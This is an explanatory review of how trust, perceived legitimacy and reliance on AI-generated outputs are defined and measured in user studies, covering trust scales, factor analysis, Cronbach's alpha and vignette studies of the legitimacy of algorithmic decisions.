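# Trust, perceived legitimacy and reliance on AI-generated outputs: how they differ and how user studies measure them

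## What trust, perceived legitimacy and reliance mean

Trust, perceived legitimacy and reliance are three terms for how people respond to the output of an AI system. Trust is an attitude of being willing to depend on the system, or expecting it to help, when the outcome is uncertain. Perceived legitimacy is the judgment that a source, a decision or a practice is proper and has a claim to acceptance. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on what the system produced. All three terms are older than chatbots. Management scholars wrote about trust between colleagues, sociologists and political scientists wrote about the legitimacy of firms and governments, and engineers wrote about how far pilots and plant operators relied on automatic controls. Researchers who study AI have adopted all three terms, and they often measure one and draw conclusions about another.

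Suppose a tenant has moved out of a flat and her landlord is keeping the deposit to pay for repainting. She asks a chatbot whether he may do that, and it replies that landlords usually have to pay for ordinary wear themselves and that she should write to ask for her money back. If she trusts the reply, she expects it to help her, even though she can't be sure it is right and could lose money if it is wrong. If she finds it legitimate, she thinks a chatbot is a proper place to take a legal question and that she ought to give its answer some weight. If she relies on it, she sends the letter. A researcher can observe whether she sends the letter, but has to ask her about trust and perceived legitimacy or infer them from what she does.

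### Trust and trustworthiness

Many definitions of trust in AI go back to *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995), which defines trust between two people at work as "the willingness of a party to be vulnerable to the actions of another party". The trusting person expects the other to do something specific that matters to her, and she is willing to be vulnerable whether or not she can monitor or control what the other does. Vulnerability implies that she has something to lose. Someone who asks a chatbot the deposit question with no deposit at stake does not need to trust it in this sense.

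Mayer and colleagues distinguish trust from predictability and risk-taking. A boss who always punishes people for bringing bad news is predictable, but that does not make employees willing to bring it to him. A farmer who plants a crop takes a risk on rain, but he does not trust the weather, because he is not making himself vulnerable to another party. The definition covers only a party whom the trusting person perceives to act "with volition" toward her. Under this definition, whether a chatbot is more like a colleague or the weather depends on whether the user perceives it as acting with volition.

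Trustworthiness belongs to the other party. Mayer and colleagues named three properties that make somebody worth trusting:

- Ability is skill within some domain.
- Benevolence is wanting to do good to the trusting person, apart from any profit in it.
- Integrity is holding to principles that the trusting person finds acceptable.

For the tenant, these become questions of whether the chatbot gets housing law right, whether it is on her side or its maker earns money by steering her to a paid service, and whether it flags what is uncertain. She may judge it favorably on one and not on another. A good record on one task also may not carry over to the next, so Mayer and colleagues thought the question "Do you trust them?" should be followed by "trust them to do what?" Trust builds on these judgments and on a general propensity to trust, which varies from person to person and is there before someone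 knows anything about the other party.

People can misjudge whether a system is trustworthy. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a system's actual trustworthiness, meaning the properties it really has, from the trustworthiness people perceive in it. A system can have either without the other. Engineers can make a system safe and accurate, but they cannot ensure that people trust it, because trust depends on impressions of competence and character, which people form from very limited cues. The paper gives the example of interpretability, where the evidence is mixed on whether people trust a system more when they can see how it works, although it seems obvious that they should.

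*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives one of the most cited definitions of trust in machines: "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. The agent can be a person or an automated system, as long as it acts on the individual's behalf, so the puzzle about volition does not arise. Lee and See interpret the "willingness" in Mayer and colleagues' definition as an intention, and they place trust before intention. They draw on a sequence from the social psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. In the tenant's case, she believes that the chatbot has learned a good deal of housing law, feels confident in it, decides to follow its advice, and posts the letter. Her trust is the confidence she feels, and reasons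 unrelated to trust could still prevent her from posting the letter.

The two definitions are close in practice, since under both, trust is a state of mind rather than behavior. But they lead to different questions. "Would you let this chatbot handle your deposit claim if you could not check its work?" is closer to Mayer and colleagues' definition, and "Do you expect this chatbot to help you?" is closer to Lee and See's.

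### Reliance

Lee and See wrote that "trust is an attitude and reliance is a behavior", and later reviews have kept this distinction. *A Survey of AI Reliance* (Eckhardt, Kühl and colleagues, 2024) treats reliance as observable, so a user who follows the AI's advice relies on it. *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (Benk, Kerstan and colleagues, 2023) describes reliance as what a person does after handing over a task, as when a physician accepts a medical system's predictions. A tenant who acts on a chatbot's answer relies on it whether the answer is right or wrong. Researchers call the acceptance of wrong output over-reliance.

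Mayer and colleagues proposed that a person acts on her trust in another party when it exceeds the risk she perceives in the situation. Risk here means the possible gains and losses, leaving aside her opinion of that party. The tenant may trust the chatbot enough to send a polite letter, which costs her a stamp, but not enough to sue, where losing might cost more than the deposit. Her trust is the same in both cases, but a researcher would judge her trusting if they saw only the letter and wary if they saw only that she never sued.

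### Perceived legitimacy

Researchers who study organisations have mostly followed a definition that the sociologist Mark Suchman gave in 1995. *Organizational Legitimacy* (Deephouse, Bundy and colleagues, 2016) quotes him as defining legitimacy as a general perception or assumption that what an entity does is "desirable, proper, or appropriate" by the norms, values and beliefs of some social system. Deephouse and colleagues, who include Suchman, would rather drop "desirable" because it invites confusion with status and reputation, and they shorten the definition to perceived appropriateness. The narrower wording suits AI well, because a tenant may think it proper to consult a chatbot and still wish she had a lawyer.

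In *Managing Legitimacy*, Suchman (1995) distinguished three forms of legitimacy. Pragmatic legitimacy rests on the audience's self-interest. A tenant may accept a chatbot's legal guidance because it is free, quick and useful to her. Moral legitimacy rests on normative approval. She may think it right that people who cannot pay a lawyer get help this way, or wrong that a company gives legal guidance without being accountable for it. Cognitive legitimacy rests on a practice being comprehensible and taken for granted. Everyone she knows asks chatbots legal questions, and she has never wondered whether people should.

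Cognitive legitimacy is awkward to study. Deephouse and colleagues distinguish organisations that an audience passively accepts from those it has examined and found proper, and they regard passive acceptance as more secure. In their example, shoppers take a long-established food company for granted, while state inspectors keep checking it and might one day fail it. A questionnaire that asks the tenant whether it is proper to consult a chatbot makes her evaluate the practice as an inspector would, so her answer may be an opinion she formed only when asked.

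The psychologist Tom Tyler's account of legitimacy emphasizes obligation. Levi, Sacks and Tyler model legitimacy as a sense that one ought to obey an authority, which then leads to compliance with its laws and regulations. People defer willingly because they regard the authority's directives as rightful, not because of incentives or sanctions. Levi and colleagues call the felt obligation value-based legitimacy and the compliance behavioural legitimacy, so in this literature too "legitimacy" can refer to both an attitude and an act. As defined above, perceived legitimacy includes only the felt obligation.

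Tyler's account fits AI systems that make decisions better than those that give advice. A chatbot that advises a tenant is not an authority, so it would be odd for her to feel bound to obey it. But if a housing tribunal let an AI system settle small deposit disputes, researchers could directly ask Tyler's question of whether she would accept a ruling against her because it came from a body with the right to make it. Suchman's idea of propriety is mostly enough for studying advice, but a study of decisions probably needs both ideas, because a person can think a procedure broadly appropriate and still feel no duty to accept its outcome.

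Suchman and Tyler both treat legitimacy as a fact about what people believe, but philosophers often use the word differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* separates a descriptive concept from a normative one. A government is legitimate in the descriptive sense if people believe that it has the right to rule, and in the normative sense if it does have that right. Song observes in *Legitimacy as Affirmation* that there is some overlap, because the attitudes in question include beliefs about what is morally appropriate, but finding out who holds them is still an empirical task. The two senses can also differ sharply. Levi and colleagues note that governments have often drawn popular support for morally dubious laws. If a survey found that most tenants accept AI rulings, the tribunal could conclude that it had their support, but not that it ought to be using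 the system.

Credibility is a separate concept that concerns whether to believe a source. In the Yale studies of persuasion from the 1950s, which Mayer and colleagues summarise, credibility depended on the speaker's expertise and on whether the speaker had a motive to lie. A neighbour who used to be a housing judge is highly credible on deposits but has no standing to settle the dispute. The sitting judge has that standing, even in the eyes of a tenant who thinks the judge got the facts wrong.

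Fairness is closer to legitimacy and easier to confuse with it. In *Governing amid Diversity*, Tyler treated fairness as a cause of legitimacy. Through two experiments and a survey about the US Congress, he compared how the legitimacy people ascribed to the institution was affected by their judgments of whether its lawmaking procedures were fair and by their agreement with its decisions. Such a test requires separate measures of fairness and legitimacy, because if a fair procedure were part of what "legitimate" meant, the two would go together by definition.

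### Where the three come apart

People can rely on a system without trusting it. Eckhardt and colleagues describe a judge who uses COMPAS, a system that rates how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend. The judge distrusts it after bad experiences but still bases a sentence on its rating, because there is no alternative or because it is convenient to pass on the responsibility. Mayer and colleagues made the same point about relationships between people, noting that a lack of alternatives can lead someone to cooperate with a colleague she does not trust. Similarly, a tenant who must file a claim by midnight may rely on a chatbot's answer she does not trust because she has no time to check it.

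The judge is an imagined case, but some data point the same way. In a cross-cultural preprint by Everett and colleagues, people said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, yet they revised their own judgments by similar amounts whichever had advised them. This result is harder to explain away than the judge's case, because the judge had no other tool available. It suggests that advice can influence people who rate its source poorly.

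People also sometimes trust a system without relying on it. Lee and See mention operators who trust the automation and intend to use it, but lack the time to engage it or find that doing so is more trouble than it is worth. Everett and colleagues cite several studies in which people reported trusting an AI system but did not use it, and suggest anxiety about new technology and high perceived risk as possible reasons. The tenant might be sure that the chatbot is right but let the matter drop because the deposit was small.

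Legitimacy can exist without trust because people can accept that a procedure was proper without expecting a good result. Firms use contracts and formal controls to manage the risk of working together, and Mayer and colleagues cite earlier work that describes these legal devices as weak, impersonal substitutes for trust that may still bring an organisation legitimacy. Similarly, the tribunal's members might adopt an AI system after a public consultation and a vote, and publish the rules for its use. A tenant could accept that the tribunal was entitled to do this, and abide by the ruling, while expecting the system to misread her evidence.

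She would have trust without perceived legitimacy if she were confident that a chatbot could predict how a judge would rule on her deposit but thought it wrong for a chatbot to make the ruling. Everett and colleagues discuss a starker example, autonomous weapons. Better sensors could make these weapons more efficient than soldiers, yet people strongly disapprove of their use in military strikes, largely because they see the weapons as less moral. Whether this is trust without legitimacy depends on how trust is defined. Everett and colleagues distinguish performance trust, which concerns whether a system works, from moral trust, which concerns whether it is ethical and sincere. Someone who believes the weapon would hit its target but objects to its use has performance trust in it without seeing its use as legitimate. That person also lacks moral trust in the weapon, so if trust means moral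 trust, there is little difference between trust and perceived legitimacy in this case. The more morality a researcher includes in the definition of trust, the harder it is to tell trust from perceived legitimacy.

### Whether an AI system is something one can trust

Some philosophers think the phrase "trust in AI" is a mistake. Everett and colleagues quote one who calls it "conceptual nonsense" and another who holds that "people trust people, not technology". The argument starts from the difference between trusting someone and merely relying on them. Annette Baier, who did much to set the terms of the debate in 1986, distinguished the two by how one may properly react when things go wrong. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports her view, a person who merely relied on someone can be disappointed, whereas a person who trusted can be betrayed. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's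 *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* gives the example of depending on somebody to act selfishly, as he always does. One may expect this and plan around it, but it is not trust, because trust involves counting on the other person to act out of good will. A chatbot has no good will toward the tenant, so if its answer costs her the deposit, then on Baier's account she has cause to feel disappointed but not betrayed, at least by the chatbot.

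Katherine Hawley based trust on commitment instead of good will. On her account, to trust someone to do something is to believe that they have a commitment to doing it and to rely on them to honour it. This handles some cases better, such as when people trust a pharmacist without supposing that he cares about them. The account does not obviously extend to AI, because a commitment requires someone who is bound by it, and a chatbot can produce the sentence "I promise" without meeting that condition. Eckhardt and colleagues list Hawley among the philosophers who argue that trust in inanimate objects is impossible.

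Confusion arises partly because philosophers and user researchers use the word "reliance" differently. For most philosophers, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, trust is a kind of reliance, though not mere reliance. In user studies, trust is an attitude and reliance is an act, so trust is not a kind of reliance. A philosopher who writes that people merely rely on AI is therefore describing how they depend on it, not how often they follow its advice.

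Psychologists mostly reply that people's attitudes are worth studying whether or not they make philosophical sense. Everett and colleagues concede that AI may be incapable of a genuine relationship of trust, but say that whether people treat it as capable of one is a separate question. As evidence that people do, they cite findings that people apply social rules to machines, perceive personalities in computers, and shift their moral judgments to match a group of AI avatars much as they would with humans. In one preprint they describe, participants thought "I trust the AI" was a sensible and natural sentence, but did not think so when "the AI" was replaced with the moon or the number five.

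The preprint's comparison with the moon and the number five is less decisive than it looks, because nobody gives either of them a task. People also say they trust their brakes, without believing that the brakes have good intentions. So the finding shows that the word "trust" comes naturally, but not which sense of it people have in mind. The autonomous weapons case is better evidence, because people do seem to hold a machine to a moral standard there. The psychologists and the philosophers could still both be right, since the philosophers are asking what trust is and the psychologists are asking what goes on in people who say they have it.

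The choice affects what a questionnaire should ask. If Baier is right, a tenant who agrees with "I trust this chatbot" cannot be reporting trust in the chatbot. She may be confused, or she may mean that she finds it reliable or that she trusts the company behind it. The researcher would do better to ask how often she expects the answers to be right and whether she thinks the company puts her interests first. A question about the chatbot's good intentions would be useful only for finding out how many respondents misunderstand what they are dealing with.

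On the psychologists' view, her answer is usable as it stands because it reports an attitude she has, whether or not that attitude is appropriate towards an AI. Questions about sincerity and ethics then belong in the questionnaire. Everett and colleagues say explicitly that moral trust requires only that people treat the AI as a moral agent, not that it be one. However, two respondents may tick the same box and mean different things, one thinking of a good tool and the other of something like a friend, and researchers cannot tell them apart with a single question about trust.

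Some researchers define trust as a form of reliance. In *Human Trust in AI*, the economist Irlenbusch (2026) explains the distinction between trust and reliance and grants that it matters, but uses "trust in AI" to mean reliance under vulnerability, uncertainty and limited control. This is defensible in a survey of experiments that mostly record what people do, and he warns that behaviour such as disclosing personal data is not by itself evidence of trust. But readers who compare his conclusions with those of a questionnaire study are comparing people's behaviour with their opinions. This problem is widespread. Benk and colleagues assembled 1,156 empirical studies of trust in AI, including any study that called its measure "trust", and found that these measures covered attitudes, beliefs, intentions and behaviour.

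## Questionnaires that measure trust in AI

Most researchers who measure trust in AI use a questionnaire. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that 89% of publications on the subject do so. A 2021 review cited in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025) counted 30 scales for trust in technology, but found that researchers most often wrote their own questions. A scale is a set of statements, or items, that people rate, for example from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). The researcher averages or adds up the ratings and treats the result as the person's level of trust.

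### How researchers make and check a scale

*The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)* (Kopka, Majeed and colleagues, 2026) shows the usual steps in developing a questionnaire. Kopka and colleagues first defined trust as willingness to follow the AI's advice because you expect it to help you, and distrust as avoiding the advice because you expect it to harm you. A language model, GPT-4.1, then wrote 60 candidate items about people's thoughts and feelings. Software removed items that nearly duplicated each other or did not group consistently, which left 28. Ten experts rated how relevant each one was, and Kopka and colleagues kept the ten items that at least nine experts approved. These include "I feel positive about relying on the AI's advice" and "I feel tense about taking the AI's advice into account". Thirty lay people checked that the wording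 was clear.

The statistical checks needed more people, so Kopka and colleagues gave 385 adults in the UK a description of a patient and asked whether they would seek emergency care, see a doctor in the next few days, or let the problem get better on its own. The participants then read an AI's advice, chose again, and filled in the scale.

The main tool at this stage is factor analysis, which shows which items rise and fall together across respondents. A factor is an unobserved quantity that would explain why certain items go together, and an item's loading is the strength of its link to the factor. In exploratory factor analysis, researchers infer the number of factors from the data. In confirmatory factor analysis, they decide beforehand which items belong to which factor, then test how closely the observed correlations match that model. Kopka and colleagues specified one factor for trust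 and one for distrust, and the model fit well. Researchers name the factors themselves by judging what each factor's items have in common, and they can get this wrong.

Researchers also compare the scores with other measurements. In this study the trust score correlated at 0.67 with an older scale for trust in automation, which it should resemble, and at 0.00 with how much effort people said the task took, which should be unrelated to trust. (A correlation of 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.) A scale should also predict the behaviour that trust is supposed to influence. Kopka and colleagues tested this on the 146 people whose first choice had differed from the AI's advice, since the rest had no reason to switch. The trust score correlated at 0.35 with switching to the AI's advice, and the older scale at 0.24. They conclude that a scale written for health advice explains behaviour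 there better than a general one. They may be right, but the difference could easily be chance, because the margins of error run from 0.20 to 0.49 for the new scale and from 0.09 to 0.39 for the older one.

### Cronbach's alpha

Researchers almost always report a scale's internal consistency, meaning how closely its items agree with one another. The standard measure is Cronbach's alpha. For a scale with k items, the formula is:

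α = k / (k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total score)

If the items were uncorrelated, the variance of the total score would equal the sum of the item variances, and alpha would be 0. When people who rate one item highly also rate the others highly, the total scores vary much more, and alpha moves towards 1.

The PT-LLM-8, for example, is a scale for language models with eight items. In *Development and validation of a scale assessing perceived trustworthiness*, Yankouskaya, Barajeeh and colleagues report an average correlation of 0.55 between the items. Suppose we rescale each item to have a variance of 1.

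- The item variances then add up to 8.
- Eight items make 28 pairs, and each pair adds twice its correlation to the variance of the total. The total therefore has a variance of 8 + 2 × 28 × 0.55 = 38.8.
- Alpha is 8/7 × (1 − 8/38.8), or about 0.91.

Yankouskaya and colleagues report an alpha of 0.907 for the rescaled items and 0.902 for the raw ones. With only three items and the same average correlation between items, alpha would be 0.79. A scale can therefore have a high alpha partly because it has many items.

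An alpha above 0.9 can mean that the items repeat each other. The five trust items in the health scale have an alpha of 0.94 and an average correlation of 0.75, and Kopka and colleagues acknowledge that such close agreement implies a narrow measure. A high alpha also doesn't show that a scale measures only one thing, and the most popular trust scale is an example of this.

### General scales for trust in technology

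Jian, Bisantz and Drury published their trust scale in 2000, long before chatbots were common. They grouped words that people associate with trust in machines and based 12 items on the groups. Seven items express trust, such as "I am confident in the system", and five express distrust, such as "The system is deceptive". Researchers who study AI tend to edit the items, for instance by replacing "the system" with "the AI". Scharowski and colleagues warn that any edit may change what the scale measures, although they made this replacement in their own study.

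The scale detects large differences between systems. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* reports two studies, each with 270 Americans, in which participants read about an AI application such as a self-driving car or an assistant that recommends phone plans. In some versions the application performed well or behaved with integrity, and in others it did not. Trust scores were between 1.5 and 2.5 standard deviations higher for the better versions. Scores also tended to be higher among people who generally trust machines, while a general tendency to trust other people made little consistent difference. Alpha for all 12 items was 0.94 in both studies, but a factor analysis of the first study's data split the items into two groups.

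The scale measures an overall impression of a system without specifying a task, which matters because a chatbot might be good at explaining tenancy law but bad at citing cases. Some items are also hard for an ordinary user to answer. Kopka and colleagues doubt that people can meaningfully say whether an AI that gives health advice "behaves in an underhanded manner", since they know nothing about how it works or who built it. They also object that the scale mostly measures perceived trustworthiness rather than trust. This seems right about "The system is deceptive", which describes the system, but less so about "I am confident in the system", which describes the user.

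Twelve items are also too many to answer repeatedly during a task, so researchers usually give the scale once, at the end. That makes it hard to see how trust falls after an error and whether it recovers. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* therefore introduces a three-item version, the S-TIAS. In two further studies, S-TIAS scores changed with a system's trustworthiness and predicted people's intention to rely on the system, in patterns similar to the full scale. However, three items cannot give dependable separate scores for trust and distrust, because at least one of the scores would rest on a single item.

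The information systems researcher Harrison McKnight and his colleagues separated trusting beliefs from trusting intentions. The belief items follow Mayer and colleagues' three properties, so respondents rate whether the other party is competent, honest and concerned for their interests. For the intention items, they rate whether they would be comfortable depending on it. A tenant who thought a chatbot knew the law but would not risk her deposit on its advice could score high on beliefs and low on intentions. *Measuring and identifying factors of individuals' trust in Large Language Models* (De Duro, Veltri and colleagues, 2025) summarises McKnight's later framework for trust in a specific technology, which also covers the user's general propensity to trust and structural assurances, such as guarantees that make a technology feel safe to use. These scales are more informative than the Jian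 scale about why someone trusts a system, but less informative about feelings, such as being reassured by a chatbot's tone.

Instead of a multi-item scale, many studies use a single question, such as "How much do you trust this system?" It takes a few seconds to answer, and researchers can repeat it after every answer the AI gives. But one rating also reflects the respondent's mood and any misreading of the question, and there are no other items to average this out. A single item has no alpha, but the average correlation of 0.55 between PT-LLM-8 items is a rough estimate of how reliable one of them would be on its own, compared with 0.91 for all eight. Unreliable scores also weaken any correlation with behaviour, so a study with a single trust question may find a weak link to reliance because it measured trust badly. Kopka and colleagues offer a four-item version of their scale for researchers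 who would otherwise use one question. It correlates at 0.96 with the full version.

### Scales for language models

The PT-LLM-8 measures a person's trust in the language model they use most. Each item completes the sentence "I trust my primary LLM will", and people answer from 0 to 10. Two of the endings are "provide information that is factually accurate and reliable" and "handle my personal data securely and confidentially". The other six cover fairness, safety, performance across topics, clear explanations, use of feedback, and compliance with the law. Yankouskaya and colleagues adapted most of these topics from TrustLLM, a framework that computer scientists use to test the models themselves, so researchers could in principle compare a model's accuracy or privacy with what its users believe about it.

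Yankouskaya and colleagues tested the scale on 752 people in the UK with an average age of 29, using half the sample to explore its structure and the other half to confirm it. They concluded that all eight items reflect a single factor, which clearly dominated in the exploratory half. Support was weaker in the confirmatory half, where the model had to allow some items to correlate for reasons beyond the shared factor, and one measure of misfit was still higher than researchers usually accept. Simulations by Yankouskaya and colleagues suggest that such a high value can occur by chance in a model with so few items.

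Even if there is one factor, the total score hides differences that matter. People gave their model 7.9 out of 10 for performing well across topics and only 5.9 for handling personal data securely. A company that improved its privacy while its model became less accurate might see no change in the total. The sample also excluded people who neither used a language model often nor relied on one significantly, so the scale is largely untested on sceptics. The validation compared scores only with other answers in the same survey, such as those about personality traits and how helpful people found the model, and nobody has yet checked them against behaviour.

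It is also somewhat unclear whether the PT-LLM-8 measures perceived trustworthiness or trust. Yankouskaya and colleagues say it measures perceived trustworthiness, and they regard trust as willingness to rely. But the item "I trust my primary LLM will provide accurate information" is an ordinary way to say that one expects accurate information, and Lee and See define trust as something close to an expectation of help. A study could reasonably use either term for its results, which is a reason to quote the items when reporting them.

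The TILLMI, or Trust-In-LLMs Index, has very different content. De Duro and colleagues based it on a distinction by the management scholar Daniel McAllister between affective trust, which rests on emotional bonds, and cognitive trust, which rests on judgments of competence. They surveyed 1,000 people in the United States and analysed the 521 who had used a language model, again with one half for exploration and the other for confirmation. Six of the original eight items survived, three in each of two factors:

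- "Closeness" (alpha 0.89) includes feeling dismay if interactions with the model suddenly stopped, expecting a caring response to wellbeing concerns, and investing time in improving one's prompts.
- "Reliance" (alpha 0.78) includes being able to rely on the model not to do careless work, trusting it more than other people, and "Despite trusting LLMs' results overall, the last word is always mine".

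The two-factor model fit the data very well, but the factors correlated at 0.94, so people who scored high on one nearly always scored high on the other. In their exploratory analysis, De Duro and colleagues had taken a correlation below 0.85 as the sign that two factors were worth keeping. Some of their other statistics also favoured a single factor, and they chose two partly on theoretical grounds. With factors this highly correlated, a researcher would struggle to show that something affects closeness but not reliance.

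The items themselves raise more doubts. Agreeing with the item about having the last word adds to the trust score, even though someone who insists on the last word is keeping control. De Duro and colleagues suspect that many respondents reacted only to the item's opening words, which are about trusting the results. They also dropped the only item about accuracy, which described models as working "with competence and precision, without hallucinations", because it did not belong clearly to either factor. The remaining items barely measure whether users think the answers are right. The factor called "reliance" consists of opinions that people report in a survey, so it does not measure whether they rely on AI in practice.

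The same people could therefore rank differently on the two scales, even though studies using either one would report the result as a finding about how people regard language models. A tenant who uses a chatbot daily for work might rate it highly for accuracy and legal compliance on the PT-LLM-8 but score low on the TILLMI because she feels no attachment to it and would never discuss her wellbeing with it.

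### Is distrust the opposite of trust?

Jian and colleagues found that trust and distrust ratings were almost perfect opposites, with correlations of about −0.95, and concluded that they are two ends of one dimension. On this view, a researcher can reverse the distrust ratings and average all 12 items. Alternatively, trust and distrust may be separate, so that a person can have a lot of both or little of either. Scharowski and colleagues give the example of somebody who has learned that a chatbot writes good poems but invents scientific references, and so trusts it with the first task and actively distrusts it with the second. Someone who has never used a chatbot has no basis for either attitude. Averaging the items might give these two people the same score, near the middle of the scale.

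To test the two views, Scharowski and colleagues showed 1,485 Americans two short videos each, one of a chatbot and one of a self-driving car. Each person saw one AI work properly and the other fail. The failing chatbot said that the sky is brown, and the failing car seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian at a crossing. After each video, people completed the Jian scale. The table shows how well each model fit their answers.

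| Measure of fit | Usual standard | One factor | Two factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFI (higher is better) | at least 0.95 | 0.887 | 0.952 |
| SRMR (lower is better) | at most 0.08 | 0.085 | 0.051 |
| RMSEA (lower is better) | below 0.06 | 0.157 | 0.103 |

The two-factor model fits clearly better than the one-factor model, although it still misses the standard on the last measure. Trust and distrust correlated at −0.70, well short of the −1 expected if they were exact opposites. Scharowski and colleagues recommend reporting separate scores for trust and distrust, and never reversing the distrust items to make a single average. The two studies of 270 people mentioned above computed that single average.

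The trust items are all worded positively and the distrust items all negatively. Some people misread negative statements or answer them carelessly, and this alone can make the negative items form a separate group. Scharowski and colleagues acknowledge the problem and note that it has distorted the results of questionnaires about usability and the look of websites, but they argue that there are theoretical reasons to separate trust from distrust and that the two relate differently to emotion. Positive feelings correlated at 0.41 with trust but only −0.17 with distrust, and negative feelings at −0.32 with trust and 0.46 with distrust. If distrust were just trust reversed, the two correlations for each kind of feeling should be about the same size. But the emotion questionnaire is also divided into positive and negative words, so people's habits in answering such words could have produced this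 pattern.

In the health advice study, Kopka and colleagues also found that two factors fit better than one. The trust score correlated more strongly with following the advice (0.35) than the distrust score did (−0.19). But the study has the same weakness, because its distrust items are all negative in tone.

A better test would mix the wording, for example by including the item "I am not confident in the AI". If that item grouped with "The AI is deceptive", the wording would probably be responsible for the split between trust and distrust. If it grouped with "I am confident in the AI", the case for two dimensions would be much stronger. Showing people an AI that is good at one thing and bad at another would also help, because the AI in each of Scharowski and colleagues' videos either worked or failed, so few viewers had reason to feel both trust and distrust. Until someone runs such a test,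 reporting both scores is safer, because readers can combine two scores but cannot recover them from an average.

### Questions about intentions, and the effect of asking

Many trust questionnaires include items about following or depending on the system. These items make sense if trust means willingness to be vulnerable, as Mayer and colleagues define it, because they ask about that willingness directly. But they make it harder to study how trust relates to reliance. Someone who agrees with "I feel comfortable about following the AI's health advice" has more or less said that she will follow it. If she then does, the researcher has measured nearly the same thing twice, and the correlation is weak evidence that a separate attitude led to the act.

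This may partly explain why the scale from Kopka and colleagues correlated more strongly with behaviour than the Jian scale did. They credit its focus on what users think and feel about a specific piece of advice rather than the system's qualities. However, three of its five trust items mention following the advice, relying on it or using it to make decisions, and participants answered them after making their final choice. People who had just switched to the AI's advice would have seemed inconsistent if they had said they were uncomfortable following it.

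Some studies measure intentions instead of behaviour. The two studies of 270 people asked participants how much they agreed with items such as "I would follow the system's recommendation". Statistical models that included trust scores accounted for more than 70% of the variation in these intentions. In the health study, the same trust scale had a correlation of 0.24 with actual switching, which corresponds to about 6% of the variation. The figures are not strictly comparable, because the first comes from models with several other variables and from people who had read about either a good or a bad system. Still, a scale can predict what people say they would do much better than it predicts what they do. For a study of reliance, it seems wiser to use items about beliefs, such as how often the respondent expects the AI to be right, and to analyse any intention items separately.

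Asking people about trust before they act would keep them from adjusting their answers to fit their choices, but the questions could influence those choices, an example of what psychologists call the question-behaviour effect. A user who has just rated an AI's reliability might check its next answer more carefully, or follow it to stay consistent with a high rating.

Schrills, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Questioning trust in AI research*, tested whether answering a trust questionnaire changes how people use an AI. In two blocks, 149 people made decisions about patterns in images known as Kandinsky Figures, with recommendations from an AI. Some participants answered the questionnaire before the first block and others only before the second, and within each group some received a longer questionnaire than others. The study compared how often people agreed with the AI and how long they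 took. Neither the timing nor the length of the questionnaire made a difference. People's reliance on the AI matched the reliability stated in the instructions and had little correlation with their trust scores.

This result is reassuring for researchers who want to ask about trust first, but it comes from one experiment whose four groups averaged fewer than 40 people each, so it could have missed a small effect. The task also may not have given participants much reason to reconsider, because they had been told how reliable the AI was. A tenant who asks a chatbot about her deposit has to judge its reliability herself, and a question about trust might prompt her to look up the law.

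## How studies measure perceived legitimacy

Researchers have no standard questionnaire for perceived legitimacy comparable to the Jian scale for trust. Some ask for a single rating, some add up the answers to several questions, and others score different parts of legitimacy separately. Almost all ask about decisions, such as who gets a job or which posts stay online. In the deposit dispute, that would mean asking what people think of a ruling by the tribunal's AI system, not of a chatbot's advice.

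### A single rating

Martin and Waldman (2022), in *Are Algorithmic Decisions Legitimate?*, showed Americans short descriptions of decisions that companies make by computer program. For each description, respondents rated their agreement with the statement "This decision is legitimate" on a slider from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The slider's position corresponded to a number from −100 to +100, which respondents could not see.

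The descriptions were factorial vignettes. To make these, a researcher writes a template with blanks, and software fills each blank at random from a short list. Martin and Waldman's template had four:

- The decision was which ads someone sees, which songs an app suggests, whether a posted video stays up, who gets a job, or which insurance claims a company pays.
- The outcome was good or bad for the person concerned.
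- The program had partly based its decision on the person's online activity, on their race and ethnicity, or on the day of the week.
- The company offered a safeguard. It gave notice that a program had decided, assessed the system's impact, had an outside firm audit it every year, hired a professional to oversee it, or let people appeal to a review board.

Because the software fills each blank independently, vignettes with bad outcomes contain roughly the same mix of decisions, data and safeguards as those with good outcomes. If the vignettes with bad outcomes get lower ratings on average, the outcome is the reason. A regression makes this comparison for all the blanks at once. Each person rated 20 to 30 vignettes, so a few hundred people produced around 10,000 ratings or more. Respondents never had to say which factors mattered to them, so it was harder for them to give the answer that looks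 most ethical.

Martin and Waldman worried that race would overwhelm everything else, so they ran nine surveys with different sets of blanks, each with 384 to 538 respondents. The table shows the main effects from the surveys with the fewest blanks.

| Change in the vignette | Survey | Effect on the rating |
|---|---|---|
| Important decision (job, insurance) instead of a minor one (ads, songs) | 2 | −47.20 |
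| Bad outcome instead of a good one | 3 | −43.90 |
| Race instead of online activity | 4 | −46.57 |
| Day of the week instead of online activity | 4 | −35.31 |
| Right of appeal instead of mere notice | 5 | +4.54 |

These effects depend on what else the vignettes mention. In Survey 7, where the vignettes also mentioned race or the day of the week, a bad outcome lowered the rating by only 15.19 points. The effect of −43.90 therefore cannot be assumed to hold in another study.

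The effect of an outcome also depends on what people would have assumed without it. Survey 2 gave no outcomes, and the typical rating, estimated by regression, was about 51 for minor decisions and about 4 for important ones. In Survey 3, good outcomes left minor decisions at 50 but raised important ones to 23, while bad outcomes lowered minor decisions to −9 and important ones to −3. People seem to have assumed that a music app would suggest songs they like, and rated it much lower when it didn't. Martin and Waldman offer a similar explanation.

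An appeal helped mainly when the outcome was bad. Decisions with bad outcomes averaged −4.07 without any safeguard and 17.89 with an appeal, still well below the 33.23 for good outcomes without a safeguard. But the figures without a safeguard come from Survey 3 and the figure with an appeal comes from Survey 9, which had different respondents. In Survey 9, which randomly chose who read about an appeal, an appeal added 8.33 points compared with notice, averaged over good and bad outcomes. When the program had used race, an appeal made no clear difference (−34.09 without and −31.94 with).

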